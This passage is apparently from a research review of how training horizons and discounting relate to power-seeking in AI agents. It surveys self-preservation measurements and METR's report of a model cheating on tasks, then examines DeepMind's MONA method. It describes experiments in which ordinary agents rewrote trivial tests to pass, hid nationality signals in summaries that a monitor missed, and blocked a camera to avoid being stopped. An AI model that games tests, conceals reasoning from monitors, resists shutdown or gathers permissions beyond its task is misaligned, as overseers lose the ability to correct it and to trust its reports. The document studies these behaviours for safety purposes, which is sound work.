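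Recent studies of trained systems measure behaviour directly, but they don't measure power-seeking at different horizons. *MONA* (2025) varies how far ahead training optimizes in a small gridworld, but it measures reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up computing power. In 26.4% of runs, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. Rates for individual models ranged from 4% to 64%.

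Zhang and colleagues varied eight pressures on the agents, none of which was the time horizon. The closest was how severe and permanent the consequences were. Agents blocked deletion in 24% of runs and a restriction in 12%. We would expect this difference from an agent that values its future rewards, but also from one that imitates how people respond to threats.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3, an openly released language model, through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Before this stage, the model showed behaviour such as self-preservation or resource acquisition in 25.0% of tests. The rate rose to 46.1% after about 200 training steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. This behaviour didn't increase steadily with more optimization, but the study didn't vary γ, so its results don't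 show whether a longer horizon would have increased it. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model at several discount rates and test them in scenarios like those in *SurvAIval*.

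## Finding how far ahead a trained system looks, and what short tasks change

To compare systems trained at different discount rates, we have to convert γ into time, because γ applies per step and a step can be any length. If a designer splits each step into m equal shorter ones, the agent stays equally patient only if the discount per new step is the m-th root of γ, because m of these multiply back to γ. The table starts from an agent with one-hour steps and γ = 0.99.

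To shorten an agent's steps without changing its patience, a designer has to keep the total discount over any stretch of time the same. If each step is split into m equal steps, the new discount factor must be the m-th root of γ, so that discounting over m steps still gives γ. The table starts from an agent with one-hour steps and γ = 0.99.

| New step length | γ that keeps the same patience | Effective horizon if γ stays at 0.99 |
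|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 | 100 hours |
| 1 minute | 0.99983 | 100 minutes |
| 1 second | 0.9999972 | 100 seconds |

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, discuss an agent that goes from 10 actions a second to 50. With γ fixed at 0.99, its effective horizon would fall from 10 seconds to 2, and restoring it to 10 would require a γ of about 0.998. They also multiply the reward for each step by the step's length. Without that correction, an agent that earns 1 per step would earn 3,600 times as much per hour if its steps were shortened from an hour to a second. Any one-off loss of reward from resisting shutdown would then be 3,600 times smaller relative to the agent's hourly reward.

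Some agents take steps of irregular length. A language-model agent might spend a second on one action and an hour on the next, if the next starts a long computation. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the difference between return counted in steps and return in continuous time matters in practice when step lengths vary at random. Discounting by elapsed time, so that a step of length t multiplies the value of later rewards by γ^t, gives such an agent a fixed horizon in real time.

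An agent can take many actions within a short calendar horizon. In 100 seconds, a person can write a few sentences, while a program that issues a thousand commands a second can take 100,000 steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Speed helps an agent less where control depends on something slow, such as a person's approval or a hardware delivery. A designer therefore has to consider both how many steps fit within the horizon and what can happen in the world during that time.

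### Four quantities called a horizon

People use "long-horizon" to describe at least four things. The training discount is the γ in the learning algorithm. Episode length is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Task length is the amount of work a system can complete, which evaluators usually express in hours of human labour. The reach of a system's goals is how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect what the system does now.

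Suppose designers train a coding agent without discounting (γ = 1), in episodes of ten turns, on bugs that would each take an engineer about two hours. The agent's goals might extend to the end of the episode, less far, or well beyond it. The theorems about power-seeking depend on how far those goals extend, because γ in the theorems is part of the agent's own objective. The training discount, episode length and task length are only evidence about this.

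The training discount can be weak evidence of how far ahead a trained system looks, because designers often choose it to make learning work. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite when a task with bounded rewards continues forever. It also guarantees that methods such as value iteration converge.

A lower γ also makes it easier to work out which action earned a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* notes that with a longer horizon, more actions could have earned the reward. Very short time steps also make it harder to tell which action is best. Tallec and colleagues prove that the effect of a single action on the total return shrinks in proportion to the step length, so a small estimation error can change the ranking of actions. In their experiments, two standard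 algorithms failed at small time steps even though γ was set correctly for the step length.

A designer who wants an agent to win a game of 10,000 steps might train it at γ = 0.99 and judge it by the final score. The discount shapes what the agent learns, because training reinforces actions according to discounted return. But moves that help to win the game often also improve the agent's position within 100 steps, so the agent can learn behaviour whose benefits come much later than its training discount would suggest. Conversely, an agent trained at γ = 0.9999 may act short-sightedly because it never learned to connect its early actions with their late results.

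### How developers train language-model agents

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each turn, an agent built on a language model writes a message or calls a tool, then receives a response. A designer can count either a token or a turn as one step. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that training methods for such agents typically count tokens, a practice carried over from single-answer tasks, and proposes counting turns instead.

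The effect of a given γ depends heavily on whether it applies per turn or per token. Take a task of ten turns with 500 tokens each and a reward at the end. If γ is 0.99 per turn, the final reward keeps about 90% of its weight. If γ is 0.99 per token, it keeps about 10⁻²² of its weight and would have practically no influence on how the agent begins.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not discounting. *EPO* (2025) describes agents trained on text-based household tasks and science experiments with γ = 1. The only reward is 1 on the last turn if the agent has completed the task. Success on turn 50 is worth as much as success on turn 5, so an optimal agent would be completely patient until the episode ends. This differs from average-reward optimality, the theorems' criterion at γ = 1, which applies to agents that run forever.

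Episodes can be short when counted in turns. In a tool-use experiment in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), the agent has up to 10 turns to handle one user request. It receives a reward of 1 if it makes the correct tool calls and leaves the program in the right state.

There is no standard set-up, however. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that implementations differ widely, and that some researchers call a single query with tool use "multi-turn". Its experiments vary how often the agent receives a reward during a task. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns credit to whole turns and then to the tokens within each turn. Such methods change how training divides credit for an outcome among earlier actions, but the length of the episode still limits how late that outcome can come.

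These are research set-ups, and companies may train their agents differently. Formally, an agent trained with no discount and a fixed budget of turns gives full weight to all rewards up to the last turn and none to any after it.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It runs an AI agent on the tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

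METR stresses that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Combining separate jobs doesn't make a task longer. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

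METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

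The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

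The type of work also matters. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal company data to calculate the length of real-world tasks that AI systems complete with an 80% success rate. The results were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

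A system that can complete a week-long task can work toward a distant result, an ability it would need to carry out a long plan for gaining power. But completing the task doesn't show that the system gives any weight to what happens afterwards, so task length is better evidence of which plans are feasible for the system than of which ones it has a reason to follow.

### Asking a model to choose between sooner and later

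A more direct approach is to use a standard test from economics, in which a model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose for a user between $100 immediately and a different sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It then finds the annual interest rate that best fits a model's choices and scores how reliably the model follows that rate.

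A 5% annual discount rate, compounded continuously, gives an effective horizon of 20 years, and a 100% rate gives one year. For an agent that acts once a minute, a one-year horizon needs a γ of 0.999998. If these answers reflected the models' own goals, even a model whose answers about money seemed impatient would be extremely far-sighted over the length of a normal task.

There are good reasons not to read them that way, since the model is choosing for someone else and interest rates affect the right answer. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should accept a delayed payment that grows faster than 5%, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it. Their choice then depends on the interest rate rather than on how much they value the future.

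Many models' answers also don't fit any sensible discount rate. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the later reward grows and less willing as the delay gets longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later payments of around $25, $55 and $85, and found that most models, including several that reason before they answer, didn't show this pattern. A discount rate fitted to such choices wouldn't describe a stable preference.

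Models may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum three weeks sooner. Its explanation was that it had recognised a psychology experiment and estimated how impatient people usually are. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but imitation is plausible for a system that learned from human writing.

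*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines a model's internal activity. The model gives each choice as a single token, so researchers can alter that activity and see whether the choice changes. This could show how a model represents delay and whether the representation affects its decisions. But the decisions are about rewards described in a prompt, and a model could process those correctly without giving weight to its own future.

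A single γ may not describe how a trained system discounts. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), compares several ways of discounting. If the weight on step t is 1/t² instead of γ^t, half of the remaining weight always lies within roughly the next t steps. By this measure, an agent would look about 10 steps ahead after running for 10 steps, and about 1,000 ahead after running for 1,000. A test early in its run would badly underestimate how far ahead it would eventually look.

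Developers cannot yet use any of these tests to measure how far ahead a system's goals reach. A better test would make the system give up some success at its task to gain a later benefit. For example, developers could give an agent the same job with budgets of 20, 50 and 200 turns, along with an optional detour to gain extra permissions. Whether the agent should take the detour depends on how much the extra permissions are worth before its turns run out, which we can calculate.

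### Why a hard stop limits the value of control

Suppose again that an agent earns 1 per step and learns that its operators will shut it down in five steps. If it doesn't discount and its episode has m steps left, preventing the shutdown saves m − 5 steps of reward. With 100 steps left, it would give up as much as 95 in reward to prevent the shutdown, the same as an agent with γ = 0.99 whose episode never ends. With 10 steps left, it would give up at most 5, while the agent whose episode never ends would still give up 95. The agent gains less by preventing the shutdown as the end of the episode approaches, and at the end it has nothing to gain by continuing.

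The same arithmetic applies to gaining power. Suppose that the agent earns r per step, and that it can spend s steps earning nothing to acquire resources that raise its reward by g per step. The detour pays off only if

m > s(1 + r/g)

A 20-step detour that doubles the agent's reward per step is worthwhile only if the episode lasts more than 40 steps, and one that adds 10% is worthwhile only if it lasts more than 220. In the proposed test, if the permissions took 20 turns to acquire and doubled the reward for each later turn, an agent that cared only about its episode should take the detour with 50 or 200 turns but not with 20. Taking it with 20 would suggest that the agent's goals extend beyond the episode, or that it had learned to gather permissions out of habit. METR varies task length, but its time horizons measure success rather than attempts to gain control, so they don't answer this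 question.

A hard stop has much less effect on how often an optimal agent avoids shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and m steps still to come, the delivery robot at the dock does best by switching off for a share of reward functions equal to

1/3 + 1/(6m)

The share is 50% with one step to come, 42% with two and 35% with ten, which is close to the limit of 33%. A discounting robot with an effective horizon of m steps has exactly the same share as one with m steps to come. Shortening a task from 1,000 steps to 10 therefore greatly reduces how much an agent would give up to keep running, but hardly changes how many goals favour continuing to run.

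All of this depends on the agent being unable to change when the task ends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps from tasks that end when the agent reaches a certain state. If an agent earns a positive reward at every step until it reaches the final state, it has a reason to avoid that state for as long as possible, which is the shutdown problem again. The button that added three steps to the coin game is another example. A clock that the agent can't influence has to end the task, and reward earned after that must not count.

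Leike describes such an agent as one that "does not care what happens" after the last step. It therefore has no reason to build up power for later, but it also has no reason to clean up. It might leave a copied password undeleted or a safeguard disabled because fixing either would bring no reward.

### Control that pays off before the stop

The formula for the detour shows which kinds of power a short task rules out. Investing money, gaining political influence or building data centres takes a long time to bring benefits. Administrator access, a second computer or a way around a slow approval process may take only a few steps to get and help with the rest of the job. A system that can do a week's worth of human work will meet many more opportunities to gain this kind of power than one that can do ten minutes' worth, even if it works much faster than a person.

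METR met a related problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated on some tasks even though METR limits the tokens and time for each run. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an estimated time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Cheating on a test isn't the same as seizing control, but both can bring a benefit before the run ends, and a time limit doesn't discourage methods that work within it.

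Shorter tasks can also make an agent more reckless. This happened with the AI assistant modelled by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, which had no future to protect in its final round.

Goals that reward certainty can also make it optimal to seek power. Suppose a coding agent has a 95% chance of completing its task, and spending ten extra turns to get administrator access would raise this to 97%. If training doesn't discount future reward and the agent has turns to spare, getting access is optimal, even if the improvement is only a hundredth of a percentage point. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the ten-turn delay reduces the value of the 97% chance to about 0.88, which is less than the 0.95 the agent can expect without access. Getting access is optimal only when γ is above about 0.998.

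The undiscounted success reward in *EPO* has this weakness in principle, since extra turns don't reduce the reward unless the agent runs out of them. A small penalty per turn or discounting by turn would help, but neither would deter an agent that could get access without using an extra turn. In that case, designers would need to penalise the access itself or make it unavailable.

An agent that finishes early might also spend its remaining turns guarding the result, such as by stopping anyone from changing its code before the final test. The hard stop limits this, because making success more certain can't earn any more reward after the test. An instruction such as "keep this service running" has no such endpoint, however short each work session is.

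### Short tasks that add up

Many agents no longer start fresh with each task. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Memory, files and permissions can carry over between sessions, so control gained in one session can be useful in a later one.

Whether this gives an agent a reason to gain control depends on how it values later sessions. If nothing after the current session counts, an optimal agent won't spend any steps helping its successor. If each session counts for half as much as the one before, the effective horizon is two sessions. If each counts for 99% as much, the horizon is 100 sessions, or more than three months of day-long sessions. The session is then in effect the time step, and the number of turns within it no longer limits how far ahead the agent looks.

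Developers can create this link without meaning to. If they score an agent on the result of 50 connected sessions, the real episode is all 50. They can also let power accumulate without giving the agent a reason to seek it in any session. For example, the agent might obtain a password it needs in one session and leave it in the memory file, where the password is available in the next session. Clearing the memory and withdrawing permissions after each session would prevent this, but would also remove much of what makes an always-on agent useful.

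Developers can also divide a long project among many agents that each do a short task. This creates no new danger of far-sighted planning in the case of METR's thousand maths problems, because each problem stands alone and no agent has to consider what the other answers are for. But when agents debug a large system, someone has to remember earlier attempts and decide what to try next. Whoever does that has a long horizon, even if every agent that writes code has a short one.

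If that planner is an AI system trained on the outcome of the whole project, the reasoning about patient agents applies fully to it. The short-horizon agents wouldn't necessarily stop it from seeking power, because an agent rewarded for completing its assignment has as much reason to complete "get access to this server" as "fix this bug", and it may not see how the assignments fit together. Short tasks do give people more points at which to inspect the work, if someone checks the sequence of assignments as well as each one.

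By OpenAI's own account, people fill the planner's role in its research. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system starts choosing which results to pursue, it will need a longer horizon than the agents it directs, even if their tasks stay short.

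## Training an agent to optimize only the next step

A hard stop limits what an agent can gain from power, and the tightest hard stop comes after one step. If training counts only the reward for the current action, the agent gains nothing by preparing for later steps. It would also be bad at most long jobs, because training would never favour an action whose benefits come only later. Designers can address this weakness by having an overseer, either a person or another AI system, judge how useful each action is likely to be and reward it immediately. Training then gives the agent no foresight beyond the overseer's.

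In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea, an "approval-directed" agent that takes whichever action it expects an overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. In chess, it would play the moves that look best to the overseer, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less harm. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, whereas an agent with a badly chosen goal might work against the people who built it.

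In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind turned this approach into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The method, described in *MONA*, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in an unintended way through several steps that only work together. It can work even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack, as long as the early steps don't look useful to the overseer, because the agent gets no credit for what those steps make possible later.

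### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, and A₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards count for nothing, as at γ = 0. (The delivery robot would be indifferent between all its actions at γ = 0, but a MONA agent isn't, because its reward depends on the action itself.)

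Suppose a coding agent has two steps to fix a bug. It can start by reading the error log or by giving itself administrator access. An overseer scores the first step, and an automatic test scores the fix. With administrator access, the agent can change the test so that any fix passes.

| First step | Overseer's score | Reward for the second step | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
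| Take administrator access | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same scores here. With ordinary training at γ = 1, the best policy is to take administrator access. With MONA, it is to read the log, because only the first score counts when the agent chooses its first step.

Lowering γ below 0.8 would also make reading the log the better choice, but that threshold depends on how much the access is worth later. If the access brought an extra 0.5 at every later step instead of just one, γ would have to be below about 0.44. With MONA, no later reward can change the choice, however large.

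However, if the overseer wrongly believed that the agent needed administrator access and scored that step 0.8, the MONA agent would take that step. It would then change the test at the second step, because that earns the most reward there.

### Which later events the agent has a reason to control

*MONA* states the difference between the two objectives in Theorem 3.1. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control the state and reward at the current step and at every later step of the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could do better on its objective by controlling that thing directly, whether or not it is able to.

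The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it optimizes. For an ordinary agent, such a chain runs through each later state to the reward at that state. A MONA agent doesn't optimize later rewards, so no such chain extends past the current step.

This explains why MONA might reduce power-seeking. An ordinary agent benefits from controlling later states because that control can bring it more reward, but a MONA agent earns nothing from later reward. However, the theorem assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the result before scoring the action, the action can affect approval through later states, so the agent again has an incentive to control them.

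### Three experiments on reward hacking

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The main reward for the code was the share of those ten tests that it passed. The researchers used the same 649 problems and the same rewards for both methods, and repeated the training ten times per method with different random seeds.

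The ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on separate tests that the agents hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agents wrote more varied tests, and their code usually worked.

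MONA removed the reason to make the tests easy, but it didn't reward thorough tests here, since the score for the first step ignored coverage. The result also depends on an unusual set-up. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to write incorrect solutions so that training had room to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what the agents tried and learned.

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a made-up loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

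In all five training runs with MONA, the agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. The ordinary agents had learned to pass information about nationality through their summaries in a form that the monitor missed.

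The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The researchers also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the untrained copy was almost as good as the agent at turning these summaries into high-scoring decisions, so the hack depended mostly on the first step. Later, the agent did much better than the untrained copy with the same summaries, which suggests that the hack had come to depend on both steps.

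### A longer horizon and a blocked camera

The third experiment is the most relevant to discount rates because the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

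Each round of value iteration extends the horizon by one step, so the researchers set the horizon by running between 1 and 50 rounds. For approval, they calculated how valuable each state would be to an agent that behaved as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval scores. With more errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which it usually succeeded without blocking the camera. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to cheat. To make use of that longer horizon, a designer would need to know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

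Blocking the camera also avoids shutdown, since the camera would otherwise end the episode. The experiment is therefore a small example of the pattern in the theorems, where a far-sighted agent disables something that would stop it and a short-sighted agent doesn't. But the researchers designed the grid to reward this behaviour, so we can't infer from it how often a longer horizon would have the same effect elsewhere.

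To separate the effect of MONA's rewards from that of what the agent happens to try, the researchers also started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one trained from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, at least in this grid.

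### When approval depends on outcomes

Process-based training scores how an agent works, and outcome-based training scores the results. Process-based scores alone don't make an agent short-sighted. In the coding and loan experiments, the ordinary agents also received a score for their first step, but training credited that step with the later reward as well.

Making the agent optimize only one step isn't enough either. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality.

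| Approval for the summary | Does training credit the summary with the reward for the agent's later decision? | Did the summaries lead to decisions based on nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's judgement of the summary | Yes | Yes |
| The result of a fixed model's decision | No | Yes |
| A model's judgement of the summary | No | No |

Only the last row is MONA as the researchers intend it. In practice, though, approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. *MONA* lists six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

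1. The overseer imagines finishing the task and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and bases approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the result.
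6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and approval is the reward it goes on to earn.

The last option is just ordinary reinforcement learning. The team expect the second option to be the best choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. Developers can spend days assessing an action before using its approval score for training.

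Better forecasts can make approval less safe. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly predict that the summary would lead to a high reward. If the overseer based approval on the market's forecast, training would reinforce the hack without the overseer learning of it. The overseer needs to understand why an action would help, and an accurate forecast of its reward doesn't explain that.

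### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits within a single step, so a designer has to decide how much the agent can do before the overseer judges it. A step could be one click, one message or a hundred commands. The DeepMind team recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. They think this could be a severe restriction for a system much more capable than people.

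Optimizing only the next step doesn't prevent power-seeking if a longer job counts as one step. If an agent worked alone for a week and the overseer judged only the finished product, the agent could gain and use a great deal of power within that step. The overseer would also be judging everything the agent did that week by its outcome. Requiring approval after every command would avoid this, but the overseer might then have to judge thousands of actions whose purpose is hard to see in isolation.

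A designer can also let the agent optimize over several steps and use approval only for what comes after them. With a horizon of M steps, training ignores all rewards beyond those steps, however large, whereas discounting only reduces their weight.

But the cutoff moves forward with the agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, counts only the current step and the next nine, and will be shut down 50 steps from now. Leaving approval aside, it would give up nothing now to prevent the shutdown. It would give up as much as 5 when the shutdown is five steps away, and as much as 9 when it is one step away. An agent that counts only the current step would never give up anything, so the two agents differ only when the shutdown is near.

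Looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward. In a three-step example in *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead finishes with a reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead finishes with −91. The researchers therefore can't prove that a shorter horizon rules out a particular kind of hack, because the first part of a long hack may happen to look good in the short term. They think an agent is much less likely to find a dangerous hack by luck than by planning, but they say MONA offers no guarantee.

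### What the method costs

MONA can perform as well as ordinary training if the overseer's judgement is good enough. The DeepMind team prove that if approval equals the reward an optimal policy would go on to earn, an agent that maximizes the MONA objective is itself optimal. They also prove a more practical version. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that would lead to the most reward if the expert took over afterwards.

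An agent trained this way could therefore outperform the people who oversee it, but it would miss good plans that they don't recognise as good. The team's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so MONA would have discouraged it. In Go this would only do harm, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, an action that nobody understands may be brilliant or a hack, and MONA gives up the brilliant actions to avoid the hacks.

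Research on chatbots gives some idea of how much is lost by optimizing only the next step. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to help users write documents, program and solve maths problems. They scored each response by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and judging how well it turned out. On average, the trained model performed 18.5% better on the tasks than the best alternative, and an AI judge rated it 46.3% more interactive. In a separate trial with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

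Those gains overstate the harm from short-sighted training, because they were measured against the original model and the same model instructed to ask more questions, neither of which had received extra training. For document writing, however, Wu and colleagues also trained versions on rewards for the immediate response alone. Compared with these, versions trained to consider one to three further turns produced better documents in shorter conversations and were more interactive. For example, they learned to ask what tone the user wanted before writing.

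This is an advantage of looking ahead, but the scores depend on simulated outcomes, and MONA's designers warn against that kind of approval. A judge could instead estimate whether a question would be useful later without simulating the conversation. None of the immediate rewards in the comparison did this, so we don't know how much of the gain MONA could recover.

Besides reducing performance, MONA fails to prevent some kinds of manipulation, including hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, an agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. Developers would need other methods to prevent these hacks, such as better tools for checking each action.

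The second is influence over the approver. A MONA agent has an incentive to control its current approval, so it gains by making an action look more useful than it is. Asking the agent to explain its actions would help an honest overseer understand them, but would also give the agent an opportunity to mislead. The incentive covers only the current score, so the agent gains nothing by winning an overseer's trust now to exploit it twenty steps later, as an ordinary agent might.

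### Replication and wider use

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) checked the camera results and tested a more realistic source of approval. In DeepMind's released data from its neural-network experiments, ordinary agents blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the data and reran the simpler value-iteration experiment, but didn't repeat the full neural-network training.

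For the extension, Heath replaced the ideal approval scores with scores from two small trained classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to cheating. Approval was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from a single run. The results show that poor approval or too little training can make an agent useless, but not whether learned approval would remain safe once the agent became competent. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as cheating, which developers wouldn't have for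 the undetected hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.

The DeepMind team also had an inconclusive result. They trained two language-model agents to bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting that ordinary agents would learn to take turns winning at very low prices and that MONA agents wouldn't. The ordinary agents tried several ways of cooperating but went back to bidding competitively. Because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

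The closest thing to large-scale use of MONA began before MONA was proposed. As Wu and colleagues note, developers have usually trained chatbots on ratings of single responses, which gives a model no direct reward for what happens later in the conversation. This resembles MONA with each response treated as one step, although the raters may not consider how useful a response will be later. Developers often train agents differently. The household and science agents described earlier, for example, received a reward only when they had finished the whole task. Training more on such final results moves developers further from MONA.

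The DeepMind team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, and that MONA would become more valuable as this got harder. METR did detect the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, so at least some hacks were still detectable then. Google DeepMind's broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats it as an open question whether short-sighted training can compete with ordinary training.

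The team make an exception for developers who need to prevent even rare, well-hidden failures. These developers might penalise an agent whenever a monitor catches it, but under ordinary training the agent can then get more reward by evading the monitor than by behaving well. MONA gives an agent no incentive to hide a step from the monitor for the sake of a later reward, so developers can train with a weak monitor at less risk of teaching the agent to evade it.

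### From reward hacking to power-seeking

All of these experiments tested reward hacking, and none measured whether MONA makes agents less likely to seek power. The coding and loan agents had no way to acquire resources, gain permissions or avoid shutdown. The camera experiment comes closest, but it used a grid of only 16 squares, and its agent could do only one thing that resembled power-seeking.

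The reason to expect a similar effect on power-seeking is MONA's objective. Acquiring resources or preventing a shutdown usually means giving up reward now for more later, so an agent that fully optimized this objective would do either only if doing so earned more reward or approval at that step.

Overseers might often approve when an agent gains power, because power is useful for their goals too. Someone who wants a bug fixed quickly may be glad when an agent asks for administrator access, and someone running a research project may welcome a request for more computers. If overseers score actions only by how much they help with the task, they will reward agents for gaining power in ways the overseers can see and understand. To discourage this, they would have to lower an action's score when it gives the agent more control than the task needs.

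Overseers would also have to keep track of every permission an agent already has, so that they are better placed to refuse further requests. Fifty small permissions may each look reasonable to an overseer who sees one request at a time, yet together they could give an agent control of a company's network. A MONA agent has no incentive to plan such a sequence, but it could still end up with that much control if overseers kept approving its requests.

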